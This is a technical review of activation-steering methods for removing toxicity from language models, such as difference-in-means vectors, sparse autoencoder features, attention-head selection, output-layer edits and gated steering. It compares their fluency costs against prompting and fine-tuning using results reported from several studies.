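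Within each model, steering reduced fluency nearly as much on harmless prompts as on toxic ones. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the shift itself, not from the replacement of abusive words. Without steering, only 22% to 42% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model, led to even one toxic continuation among the 25.

The loss of fluency for a given drop in toxicity also varies between models. The last three models in the table had the same strength setting, yet OPT's toxicity fell less than MPT's and its perplexity rose about four times as much. Here too, within a single model, perplexity rises faster as toxicity falls further. Li and colleagues varied the strength for GPT-2 Large on a smaller set of 100 prompts. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered toxicity from 0.270 to 0.203 and raised perplexity from 32.1 to 39.4. At 0.6, toxicity was 0.107 and perplexity was 66.4.

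In another 2024 ablation, Singh and colleagues tested how steering affects harmless text. They steered the last layer of GPT-2 Large either at every token or only where the activation was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. They scored the model's continuations of non-toxic prompts and measured how well it predicted WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that needs no detoxifying.

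| Method | Tokens steered | Worst-of-25 toxicity | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.39 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching | Toxic only | 0.33 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Mean matching | All | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | Toxic only | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | All | 0.17 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

Mean matching at every token, which uses a fixed vector, raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by only 5%. The larger rise, from 22.6 to 54.0, did not come from a fixed vector. Mean matching also lowered toxicity about as much as mean-and-covariance matching did when Singh and colleagues restricted that method to toxic tokens.

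The one-dimensional example shows why mean-and-covariance matching is so harmful when it is applied to every activation. Two harmless activations at 3 and 5 are two units apart. Mean matching moves them to 1 and 3, which are the wrong positions, but keeps them two units apart. Mean-and-covariance matching moves them to 2.5 and 3.5, which halves the distance. This map corrects the spread of toxic activations, but harmless ones already have the right spread, so it distorts the differences that the model uses to choose between words. In a real model, this can happen along every direction at once.

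The fixed vector raised perplexity by 31% on the model's own output but by only 5% on Wikipedia, so a paper that reported only the Wikipedia figure would suggest that the vector has little effect on fluency. Some gap between generating text and predicting human writing is usual. Another likely reason for the difference is that encyclopedia articles contain few of the words that a vector built from online comments penalises.

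### Longer texts and lost facts

The experiments discussed so far all used continuations of about 20 tokens. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had models summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers in up to 300 tokens. They tested 13 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for toxicity, sentiment, topic and readability, and applied them at eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 source texts per setting.

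Steering away from toxicity made no measurable difference because the unsteered summaries contained almost none, so the study can't show how much toxicity a vector removes. It does show how strongly one can steer a model before its writing gets worse. Braun and colleagues had an LLM judge rate summaries steered for readability on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row combines steering toward simpler and toward more complex language.

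| Strength, either direction | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.89–0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69–0.72 | 0.72–0.84 |
| 2 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.68–0.69 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.33–0.37 |

The vector is the difference between the two class averages, so adding it at a strength of 1 moves the average state of one class to the average of the other. Quality held up until a strength of about 1 and fell quickly beyond it, which suggests treating 1 as a rough upper limit for vectors of this kind. Larger models tolerated higher strengths.

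The limit also depends on the concept. With Llama 8B, summary quality was stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but the toxicity vector did serious damage above 1. That damage came from adding toxicity to a model trained to avoid toxic text. The output stayed mostly non-toxic until about strength 2, then broke down into loops of abusive words. Removing toxicity steers the model in the opposite direction, so this damage is not good evidence of how detoxification affects quality.

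Before the loops began, the models often invented facts that suited the vector. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B summarised an article about Finnair's flights over Ukraine as a story about an airline facing criticism on social media. With the positive-sentiment vector at 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". That sentence is fluent and on topic, so perplexity and topicality scores wouldn't reveal the problem. A detoxification vector that partly overlaps with positive sentiment could distort a summary of an angry dispute in the same way. Braun and colleagues found that invention was much more common with sentiment than with readability, presumably because changing the tone often requires different facts and simplifying the style doesn't.

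### What the examples put into the vector

How much steering harms fluency also depends on the examples used to compute the vector. A difference in means includes every average difference between the toxic and harmless examples, so subtracting it pushes the output toward whatever the harmless ones are like. If they are clumsy, the output becomes clumsier. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, for example, made harmless sentences by masking the offensive words. In a text generator, a vector computed from such pairs might point partly toward sentences with missing words. If the harmless examples are more polished than the toxic ones, subtracting the vector also adds polish, which could make the text bland or stilted at high strengths.

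Li and colleagues tried to build their vector from pairs of texts that differed in toxicity but not in fluency. They generated 10,000 unprompted texts with GPT-2 Large and kept the 500 that Perspective API scored as most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrote each one politely with the same meaning. They discarded pairs whose two texts had very different likelihoods under the model, reasoning that such pairs may differ in fluency or coherence as much as in toxicity. They then added a short toxic or non-toxic cue to each remaining text and averaged the differences over 20 randomly chosen pairs to get the vector.

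Matching on likelihood is sensible but imperfect, because likelihood is not the same as fluency. A well-formed insult may be improbable only because it contains a rare slur, so a polite text with the same likelihood must be improbable for some other reason, such as awkward phrasing. The filter could therefore remove a difference in likelihood but introduce one in fluency.

Li and colleagues did not run their method without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown. They varied the examples in other ways, using GPT-2 Large and 100 prompts.

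| Examples behind the vector | Worst-of-25 toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 matched pairs (the standard method) | 0.203 | 39.4 |
| Toxic and harmless texts not matched in meaning | 0.216 | 41.6 |
| 10 matched pairs | 0.209 | 51.9 |
| 60 matched pairs | 0.213 | 43.4 |
| Matched pairs from an existing dataset | 0.327 | 32.1 |

Using pairs that were not matched in meaning raised perplexity by 5%. Using 10 random pairs instead of 20 raised it by 32%, with almost the same toxicity. The choice of examples clearly affects fluency, but the effect of matching is too small to distinguish from chance differences in which pairs were sampled. The standard method's sample may also have been favorable by chance, since its perplexity was lower than with 60 pairs.

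At equal perplexity, Li and colleagues' standard vector, built from examples based on the model's own toxic text, removed more toxicity than the vector from the existing dataset, although the latter seems to harm fluency less. With the standard vector turned down to strength 0.3, both vectors gave a perplexity of 32.1, but toxicity was 0.270 with the standard vector and 0.327 with the one from the existing dataset.

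Adding more pairs averages out accidental differences between the toxic and harmless examples, but not systematic ones. If GPT-2 writes every toxic example and GPT-4 every harmless one, the vector will point partly from GPT-2's style toward GPT-4's, however many pairs there are. Braun and colleagues avoided this problem by having one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, write both halves of each toxicity pair. The direction of their vectors changed little after about 100 pairs. That rules out chance in the selection of pairs as a major influence, but the direction can still include differences in length, formality or fluency.

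## Do smaller or selective interventions keep the text fluent?

A fixed steering vector shifts the whole activation at every token, whether or not anything toxic is about to appear. Researchers have tried to limit this by editing fewer parts of the model, such as a few learned features or attention heads, or by intervening only when a detector finds toxicity. Both approaches can reduce the damage to fluency. But a method that rarely intervenes will score well on any average over ordinary text, so we also need to check how fluent the texts it changed are.

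### Sparse autoencoder features

A difference in means may mix toxicity with anger, slang and sentence length. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to pull such mixtures apart. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of numbers f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = r(Eh + b)

rebuilt h = Df + c

Training determines the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c, and r sets negative or small values to zero. The list f is much longer than the activation (about 25,000 numbers versus 768 in GPT-2 Small), but training keeps most of its numbers at zero for any given token. Each number in f is called a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in activation space. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it.

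Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used ready-made autoencoders to detoxify GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed in a string of profane and derogatory words, noted which features were active on the most tokens, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand, which left three to eight per layer. They then tried two interventions. Ablation sets a toxic feature to zero, so it removes only what is there. Steering subtracts the feature's direction d:

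h' = h − sMd

Here M is the highest value the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data, and s is a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Constant steering intervenes at every token. Per-input steering intervenes throughout a text if any token activates the feature above a threshold, and per-token steering intervenes only at the tokens that activate it above the threshold.

Editing just one feature out of thousands can move the activation a long way. The features that Goyal and colleagues plotted were above zero on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, but constant steering at strength 1 subtracts the feature's highest observed value at every token, including those where there was nothing to remove.

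The models continued 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke toxicity, and an LLM judge rated the fluency of 250 of the steered continuations. Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma, without much harm to fluency. Constant steering removed more toxicity. With one feature from GPT-2's fifth layer, toxicity was close to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5, but almost every continuation was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above.

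Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as before at nearly every setting, while toxicity fell to 0.11 at strength 2.5. The exception was per-input steering at strength 2.5 on layer 20, which produced noticeably more incoherent text. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate steering better because it is larger or because it uses a different type of autoencoder. The steering may also have been weaker relative to Gemma's activations. Strength is a multiple of each feature's own maximum, so a setting of 2.5 could be a large part of the activation in one model and a small part in the other. Gemma's toxicity also never got as close to zero as GPT-2's, so these results don't compare the two models' fluency at equal levels of removal.

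On GPT-2, both conditional versions kept more of the text at least partly fluent than constant steering did, but they also left more toxicity. Per-token steering left 0.05 to 0.12 more than per-input steering. This is likely because the feature responds to a swearword once it is in the text, while the activation just before it, which the model uses to predict the swearword, may not trigger the gate.

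Constant steering at 2.5 hardly changed the scores on seven standard benchmarks. The largest drop was about 6%, on one of GPT-2's tests. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is intact and that it only has trouble producing replacement words. But GPT-2 Small does little better than guessing on several tests of this kind, so its scores had little room to fall. The scores also stayed level at a strength where the model could no longer write a sentence.

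When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's 16,000-feature autoencoder with a 65,000-feature one, steering with the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. Broad features tend to split into narrower ones in larger autoencoders. For example, a feature for words starting with L can split into one for uppercase L and one for lowercase. Subtracting the sum of the layer's toxic features reduced the gap to 0.01 without hurting fluency. The number of features that make up "toxicity" therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size, so it is hard to say what the smallest sufficient edit would be.

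### Attention heads

Steering can also target only some of a model's attention heads. The usual method trains a probe on each head's output and steers the heads whose probes best distinguish toxic from harmless text. But an accurate probe shows only that a head carries information about toxicity, and the model may not use that information when it generates text.

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that a text would be toxic with some property present and harmless with it absent. Suppose that out of 100 contexts, 30 lead to toxic text either way, 50 lead to harmless text either way, and 20 lead to toxic text only when the property is present. The probability is then 0.2. Nobody can observe the same context both with and without the property, so the researchers estimate a lower bound.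 A linear model predicts the toxicity label from a head's output and 32 numbers that summarise what all the heads have in common, such as topic and style. A head scores well if its output still helps predict the label after accounting for what the heads share.

Calling the score "causal" overstates it, because it comes from labelled texts, not from switching heads on and off. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim full causal identification. The results of steering the chosen heads are better evidence.

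A comparison of causal and probe-based selection of attention heads covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. In all 12 combinations, steering the causally selected heads left less toxicity, by 0.01 to 0.05. An LLM judge rated the resulting text as more fluent than the text from probe-selected heads in nine combinations, equally fluent in two and less fluent in one. Compared with no steering, steering the causally selected heads reduced toxicity moderately, by 10% to 49%, and lowered fluency in 7 of the 12 combinations.

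Two people also rated 60 outputs from LLaMA-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. Without steering, average toxicity was 0.240 and average fluency was 1.89 out of 2. Steering probe-selected heads gave a toxicity of 0.203 and a fluency of 1.75, while steering causally selected heads gave 0.184 and 1.79. The difference in toxicity between the two selection methods amounts to about one text in 60.

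Choosing heads carefully did not prevent collapse at high strength. These results are for ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with polite rewrites:

| Model | Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
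| Mistral-7B | None | – | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Steering fewer than 2% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads was enough to ruin its text. In both models, toxicity came close to zero only when fluency had collapsed.

### The output layer

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue in *Redefining Experts* that the parts of a model that recognise toxicity differ from those that produce it, and that suppressing the parts that recognise it damages the model's understanding of language. They therefore edit only the last step, where a matrix W turns the final activation into a score for each word. Their method, EigenShift, uses the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, which breaks this step into three operations: measuring the activation along perpendicular directions vᵢ, multiplying each measurement by a number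 σᵢ, and converting the results into word scores.

The researchers collect the activations that come just before toxic words and before harmless ones, and find the directions along which the two averages differ most. They then multiply σᵢ for those directions by a factor β below 1. Although this changes the model's weights, it has the same effect as partly projecting the chosen directions out of the final activation:

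h' = h − (1 − β) × sum of (vᵢ·h)vᵢ over the chosen directions

The edit is a full projection when β = 0 and halves each component when β = 0.5. The candidate directions come from W rather than from toxic text, so there is no reason to expect any of them to align with toxicity. If toxicity is spread over several directions, the edit has to weaken all of them, including whatever else they represent.

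| Model | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 11.13% → 4.71% | 6.23 → 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89% → 4.65% | 6.26 → 9.89 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74% → 3.24% | 8.99 → 9.33 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13% → 2.33% | 6.80 → 6.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% → 8.01% | 22.14 → 21.97 |

The outcome depends heavily on the model. Falcon's toxicity fell by two thirds while its perplexity rose 4%. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, toxicity fell by a little over half while perplexity rose 58%. GPT-2 XL barely changed. MPT appears to do best, but its starting figure is identical to LLaMA-2's, which may be a copying error.

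EigenShift is always on, so the Wikipedia text also goes through the edited layer. The small rise for Falcon is thus evidence that the edit does little harm to ordinary text. It does not measure the fluency of the detoxified continuations, for which Shaik and colleagues print an example but no scores. The prompt in that example begins a news report about a gang. The original model wrote that the men had allegedly raped a girl, and the edited one wrote that they "were allegedly involved in the assault" of a girl. The new sentence is fluent but vaguer about the crime, and the old one was hardly abusive.

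The same study shows that a "selective" edit can easily be a large one. Earlier methods treat a neuron as a toxicity expert if its AUROC is above 0.5, meaning that a random toxic text activates it more strongly than a random harmless one more than half the time. In Llama 3.1, 18.6% of neurons meet this threshold, most of them barely. When Shaik and colleagues set such neurons to zero in LLaMA-2, toxicity fell to 0%, but perplexity rose from 6 to about 43,500.

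### Steering only when a detector fires

Harmless prompts lose almost as much fluency to a fixed vector as toxic ones do, and a gate is meant to spare them. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, put a probe at each steered layer and use its output as the gate:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

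h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

T is any steering method, and g is the probe's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from toxic text. If T subtracts αv, the formula becomes h' = h − gαv. With α = 5, this subtracts 0.1v from a token's activation when g = 0.02 and 4.75v when g = 0.95.

The probe needs only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. These sentences have no labels showing which tokens are toxic, so the researchers train the probe on activations averaged over each sentence, then apply it to single tokens during generation. They first reduce each activation to its five main directions of variation, because a probe with thousands of weights could separate 64 sentences by chance.

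They tested the gate with three steering methods, on prompts written to elicit toxic answers. For each method, they chose the strength that left the least toxicity without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. The results for difference-in-means were:

| Model | Steering | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 25.50% | 13.65 | 60.83% |
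| | Ungated | 13.67% | 14.27 | 60.02% |
| | Gated | 8.64% | 14.16 | 59.84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 18.53% | 14.81 | 53.08% |
| | Ungated | 4.51% | 15.52 | 51.79% |
| | Gated | 3.48% | 14.78 | 51.78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 29.39% | 10.66 | 74.19% |
| | Ungated | 14.19% | 11.12 | 73.05% |
| | Gated | 9.79% | 11.02 | 73.02% |

In all three models, the gated version left less toxicity at a slightly lower perplexity, and its MMLU score was within 0.2 points of the ungated version's. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also compared the two versions across the full range of strengths, and report that the gated one had higher MMLU and lower perplexity at any given level of toxicity. However, MMLU still fell by about a point in each model, which shows that the gate lets some steering through on harmless text.

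*GAPS* adds a gate for each number in the activation. A token-level gate adjusts how strongly to steer a token, but the whole vector then applies, including the parts that push numbers already at harmless values. The fuller rule for the number in position d is:

new h_d = h_d + α × g(h) × a_d × p_d × v_d

Here v points from toxic to harmless, and g is a token-level gate like the one above. The fixed switch a_d is 1 if position d reliably distinguishes toxic from harmless examples and 0 otherwise. The researchers also fit one normal distribution to the toxic examples and another to the harmless ones, and the switch p_d is 1 only if the current value is more likely under the toxic distribution. If a position averages 6 on toxic text and 4 on harmless text with equal spread, a value of 5.5 gets steered and a value of 4.5 doesn't.

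The table below uses the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. MMLU here is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option.

| Gates | Gemma-3 4B: toxicity, perplexity, MMLU | Qwen-3 1.7B: toxicity, perplexity, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52%, 16.06, 0.586 | 6.42%, 13.43, 0.539 |
| Token gate only | 3.52%, 15.76, 0.573 | 4.06%, 13.80, 0.545 |
| Token gate and a | 2.06%, 16.34, 0.571 | 3.18%, 14.01, 0.544 |
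| Token gate and p | 1.26%, 15.29, 0.572 | 1.86%, 14.08, 0.540 |
| All three | 0.48%, 16.54, 0.569 | 2.32%, 14.07, 0.538 |

Most of the improvement comes from *p*, the switch that checks the current value. Also using *a* helped on Gemma but made the result slightly worse on Qwen. At matched toxicity, the per-position gates gave perplexity equal to or lower than that of the token gate alone on both models. They also kept MMLU scores clearly higher on Gemma but made little difference on Qwen.

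### Choosing among several vectors

One vector may not suit every kind of toxicity. The Jigsaw comments that many researchers train on include 8,449 obscene ones but only 478 threats, so a single probe will mostly learn obscenity. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) trained five probes on GPT-2 Large's last layer, one each for insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and other toxicity. A training penalty for pointing in similar directions reduced the probes' average cosine similarity from about 0.36 to 0.25.

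At each step, the program averages the activations of the text so far and finds the probe with the highest cosine similarity to that average. It then subtracts that probe's direction from the final activation. The amount it subtracts depends on how much the subtraction would change the next-word probabilities. If all five similarities are negative, it subtracts nothing.

The full method reduced toxicity on the 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.4153 to 0.0892 (78.52%), while a single probe reduced it to 0.2241. The full method raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 18.7715 to 18.7813, or 0.05%, while the single probe raised it to 20.11. The extra probes helped most with the rarer categories. On prompts about threats, five probes removed 72% of the toxicity even with a fixed amount of subtraction, compared with 41% for a single probe. For obscenity, the figures were 53% and 48%. On FairPrism,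 a different set of prompts, the full method removed 37% of the toxicity, about half as much as on the main test.

### What the averages leave out

The reported fluency loss for removing 78% of toxicity is only 0.05% because the method rarely steers ordinary text, as a control experiment by Cho and colleagues shows. When they subtracted the closest probe's direction even at negative similarities, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose to 21.90, which is 17% above normal, so the vectors do affect ordinary text when applied to it. In another variant, without the probe for other toxicity, perplexity matched the unsteered model's to four decimal places, presumably because no vector was ever applied.

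Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide severe damage to a few of them. If steering makes perplexity ten times worse on a share q of the tokens and changes nothing elsewhere, overall perplexity is multiplied by 10^q. A rise of 0.05% could then come from a tenfold increase on one token in about 4,400, and the 5% limit in the other two gated studies would allow the same increase on 2% of tokens.

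In an extreme case, the program could print commas whenever its gate detected abuse. Toxicity would be close to zero, and Wikipedia perplexity would hardly change. An unchanged average perplexity therefore shows that the detector can tell toxic contexts from ordinary ones. Only the steered continuations can show whether the model can write well in a toxic context without being toxic.

Neither Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues nor *GAPS* reports fluency scores for continuations of prompts that open the gate. They measure toxicity on those prompts, but they measure perplexity and MMLU on texts that mostly leave the gate closed. In the best *GAPS* result, toxic continuations fell from about 65 in 1,000 to 5, but nobody checked whether the other 60 were still fluent.

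Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues print few examples, but these give reason for concern about fluency. To avoid offensive text, they steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. One prompt was about a monkey that eats 20 bananas a day. With the gate and difference-in-means steering at strength 2, the continuation had no bananas, but the monkey "lives in the file" with a name ending in ".txt". Ungated steering at strength 1 gave a readable sentence that still mentioned bananas. With two other steering methods, the gated continuations were garbled but partly readable. On a fairy-tale prompt without bananas, the gated model told a normal story, while the model with ungated vectors produced computer code or an ancient Chinese text. The gate therefore protected the unrelated prompt, but where it opened, removing the concept also made the text less coherent. These are only two prompts,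 and a refusal is an odd way to continue a story about a monkey.

*GAPS* also tested removing seven everyday concepts, such as football and clouds. Within the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, using all the gates together on Gemma reduced these concepts by only 47%, compared with 93% for toxicity. This may be because the test text comes from Wikipedia, which has many articles about football and very little abuse. A football gate would open on that text, so its damage would count towards the perplexity limit, while a toxicity gate would mostly stay closed.

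Gating can still be useful because most requests to a deployed model aren't toxic, and a gate spares them the degradation that a fixed vector causes in all text. There is also some evidence that text can stay fluent when the gate opens and steering is applied. Cho and colleagues asked four language-processing experts to compare continuations of 100 provocative prompts. The experts rated the steered text as less toxic than GPT-2 Large's own and about as natural. The steered continuations were also only slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.949 to 0.935. This is better evidence than any Wikipedia score, although the texts were only 20 tokens long and GPT-2 Large is a weak baseline for naturalness.

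### Limiting how far the activation moves

When a gate does open, the activation can still end up far from any ordinary state. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combine steering with three guards against this. The first restores the activation's norm, or length. In its usual form, the program rescales the steered activation h' to the length it had before:

h'' = h' × (length of h) / (length of h')

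Restoring an activation's norm (its length) after steering can stop it from growing or shrinking, but can't ensure that it looks natural. Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and steering subtracts 3 from the first number. The result is (0, 4), which rescaling turns into (0, 5), changing the second number even though steering hadn't. If steering subtracts 6 instead, the result is (−3, 4). This already has length 5, so rescaling doesn't change it, although the first number has changed sign.

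The second safeguard clamps the steered features to values between 0 and 40, which directly limits how far steering can move along the chosen direction. The third is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words already in the text.

Eshraghi and colleagues measured perplexity and repetition in steered continuations of up to 128 tokens. Both were much lower with the guards on. But a repetition penalty reduces repetition whether or not the activations are healthy. They also switched the guards on or off only as a group, so we can't tell how much the first two contribute.

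In the study's main experiment, a random gate steered each token with probability p, regardless of toxicity, and otherwise left the activation unchanged. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. In one example, the prompt was a profane chat message about rich kids. The unsteered continuation contained profanity about being depressed. With half the tokens steered, the continuation was "im so tired of this", which fits the conversation and contains no swearing.

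Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering every token is largely unnecessary. Attention probably explains part of this, since later tokens can attend to the steered states of earlier ones. But the study kept the strength fixed, so steering half the tokens also halved the total amount of steering. Steering every token at a lower strength might have worked just as well. In their experiment on adding fear to a text, the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, as we would expect if the effect depends on the total amount of steering.

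Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, choose where the activation should end up rather than how far to move it. They measure its position along the steering direction and intervene only if it is on the wrong side of a boundary set by a classifier. One version, steering to a target projection, moves the activation to a fixed value typical of the wanted behaviour. A second version reflects it across the boundary, to the same distance on the good side.

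Applied to toxicity, both methods would avoid shifting activations too far, as subtraction can, or setting their toxicity component to an untypical value of zero, as plain projection does. Suppose again that harmless text averages 4 along the toxicity direction and toxic text averages 6, with the boundary at 5.

| Before | Subtract 2 | Plain projection | Target projection (to 4) | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
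| 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Only the two new methods leave the harmless activation at 4.5 unchanged. Target projection jumps at the boundary, moving an activation of 5.01 to 4 but leaving one of 4.99 unchanged. Reflection avoids this jump because it moves 5.01 only to 4.99.

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty and compassion, not toxicity. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. An LLM judge scored the coherence of the steered responses, so the test covers text where the gate needed to intervene. At the best layers, honesty reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 with coherence of 87 to 89, and compassion reached 71 to 78 with coherence of 87 to 95. They had chosen settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, which partly guaranteed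 the high coherence scores but not the strong steering effects.

Plain steering at a fixed strength also achieved this in single responses. But in conversations of 5 to 10 turns, it made the model repeat itself heavily, both within a response and from one turn to the next. Target projection and reflection produced much less repetition while keeping the honesty or compassion. Fixed steering also lowered benchmark scores the most. Reflection preserved them best, and target projection did nearly as well except when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards honesty.

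## Does steering remove a concept better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Prompting a model to be polite is the easiest way to stop it from being abusive, and fine-tuning it takes more work. A steering vector is worth its side effects only if it removes more toxicity than these alternatives or does less damage. Macocco and colleagues compared all three in the study that also tested fluency measures, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion).

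| Method | What it does | Toxicity examples it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts one of ten requests for polite text before the prompt | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small addition to the attention weights to predict harmless text | 455 toxic openings with harmless continuations |
| CAA (contrastive activation addition) | Adds a difference-in-means vector at every new token | 356 toxic and 379 harmless texts |
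| ITI (inference-time intervention) | Pushes activations across the boundary of a linear classifier | The same 735 texts |
| Linear AcT (activation transport) | Rescales and shifts activations so that toxic ones resemble harmless ones | The same 735 texts |

Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* introduces Linear AcT, which uses optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Like mean-and-covariance matching, Linear AcT corrects both the average and the spread of the toxic activations, so it can also move harmless activations closer together when they needed no correction.

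All three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin. The test prompts came from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set written to provoke toxic answers, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 0 (explicitly toxic) to 2 (not toxic). But prompting and fine-tuning added concepts such as "carrot" more reliably than steering did, and the resulting text was more fluent.

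The paper plots these scores as bars, but other experiments with TET indicate their approximate size. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested ungated difference-in-means steering, which is CAA, and ITI within the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. Depending on the model, CAA removed 46% to 76% of the toxicity and ITI removed 35% to 62%. In *LinEAS* (2025), Linear AcT left less toxicity than ITI on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (13.9% against 18.2%) but slightly more on Gemma 2 2B (7.8% against 7.2%). Findings on side effects also differ. Macocco and colleagues found that CAA best balanced effectiveness and fluency among the steering methods when adding concepts, while *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) discounts CAA's toxicity results because the method damaged the model too much.

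### Why the order might reverse

The training data put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The steering methods learned from both toxic and harmless texts, but LoRA was trained only on harmless continuations. Training on good examples lowers the probability of bad ones only indirectly. Suppose a model gives an insult a probability of 0.4 and a polite word 0.1. If fine-tuning raises the polite word to 0.3 and lowers everything else in proportion, the insult is still at 0.31. Lowering the insult's logit by 2 instead, as a vector at the last layer could, reduces its probability to 0.08.

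Macocco and colleagues also chose the learning rate and other LoRA settings by testing them on a few of the concepts they wanted to add, so those settings may not be the best for removing toxicity.

Prompting may have done badly because the prompts were simple. The researchers took all ten from earlier work, including one that asks for text like that of a "peaceful, ethical, and wise person like Martin Luther King Jr." They acknowledge that automatically optimised prompts might do better. Simple prompts may also be better at adding a concept than removing one, especially in base models. A prompt about being an expert on carrots makes carrots more likely just by mentioning them, but a prompt that forbids racist and sexist language also mentions what it forbids, so it works only if the model follows the instruction.

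The two tests also used different kinds of prompts. The addition test used neutral requests such as "Describe a place", which the model could easily answer while mentioning a carrot. The removal test used prompts designed to produce abuse, so the request for politeness conflicted with text that came after it. A vector acts on the activations regardless of the prompt. The difference in prompts alone could produce the reversal, even if removing a concept by prompting is no harder than adding one.

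Another explanation is that even a crude disturbance can remove a concept from the text, though it is unlikely to insert a particular one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes attempts to replace one answer with another by editing a model's internal features. In 36% to 66% of cases, depending on the subject, the old answer disappeared but the new one did not appear, and the model wrote something generic or incoherent. Editing random sets of features also suppressed the old answer, at a rate within 25 percentage points of the rate for the chosen features in three of four subjects.

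Damaging the text can raise a removal score, but it wouldn't raise an addition score. Macocco and colleagues report fluency only for the runs that added concepts, so some of steering's lead in removing toxicity could come from broken text. They also test each method at only one setting, so their comparison can't show how much toxicity each would remove at equal fluency.

### Fine-tuning on what to avoid

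Fine-tuning does much better when the model trains on bad examples as well as good ones. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with subtracting a toxicity probe's weights from the last layer at every token. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The models continued the 1,199 provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

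| Model | Toxicity before | After steering | After DPO | Rise in perplexity, steering | Rise in perplexity, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 12% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 118% | 112% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 148% | 72% |
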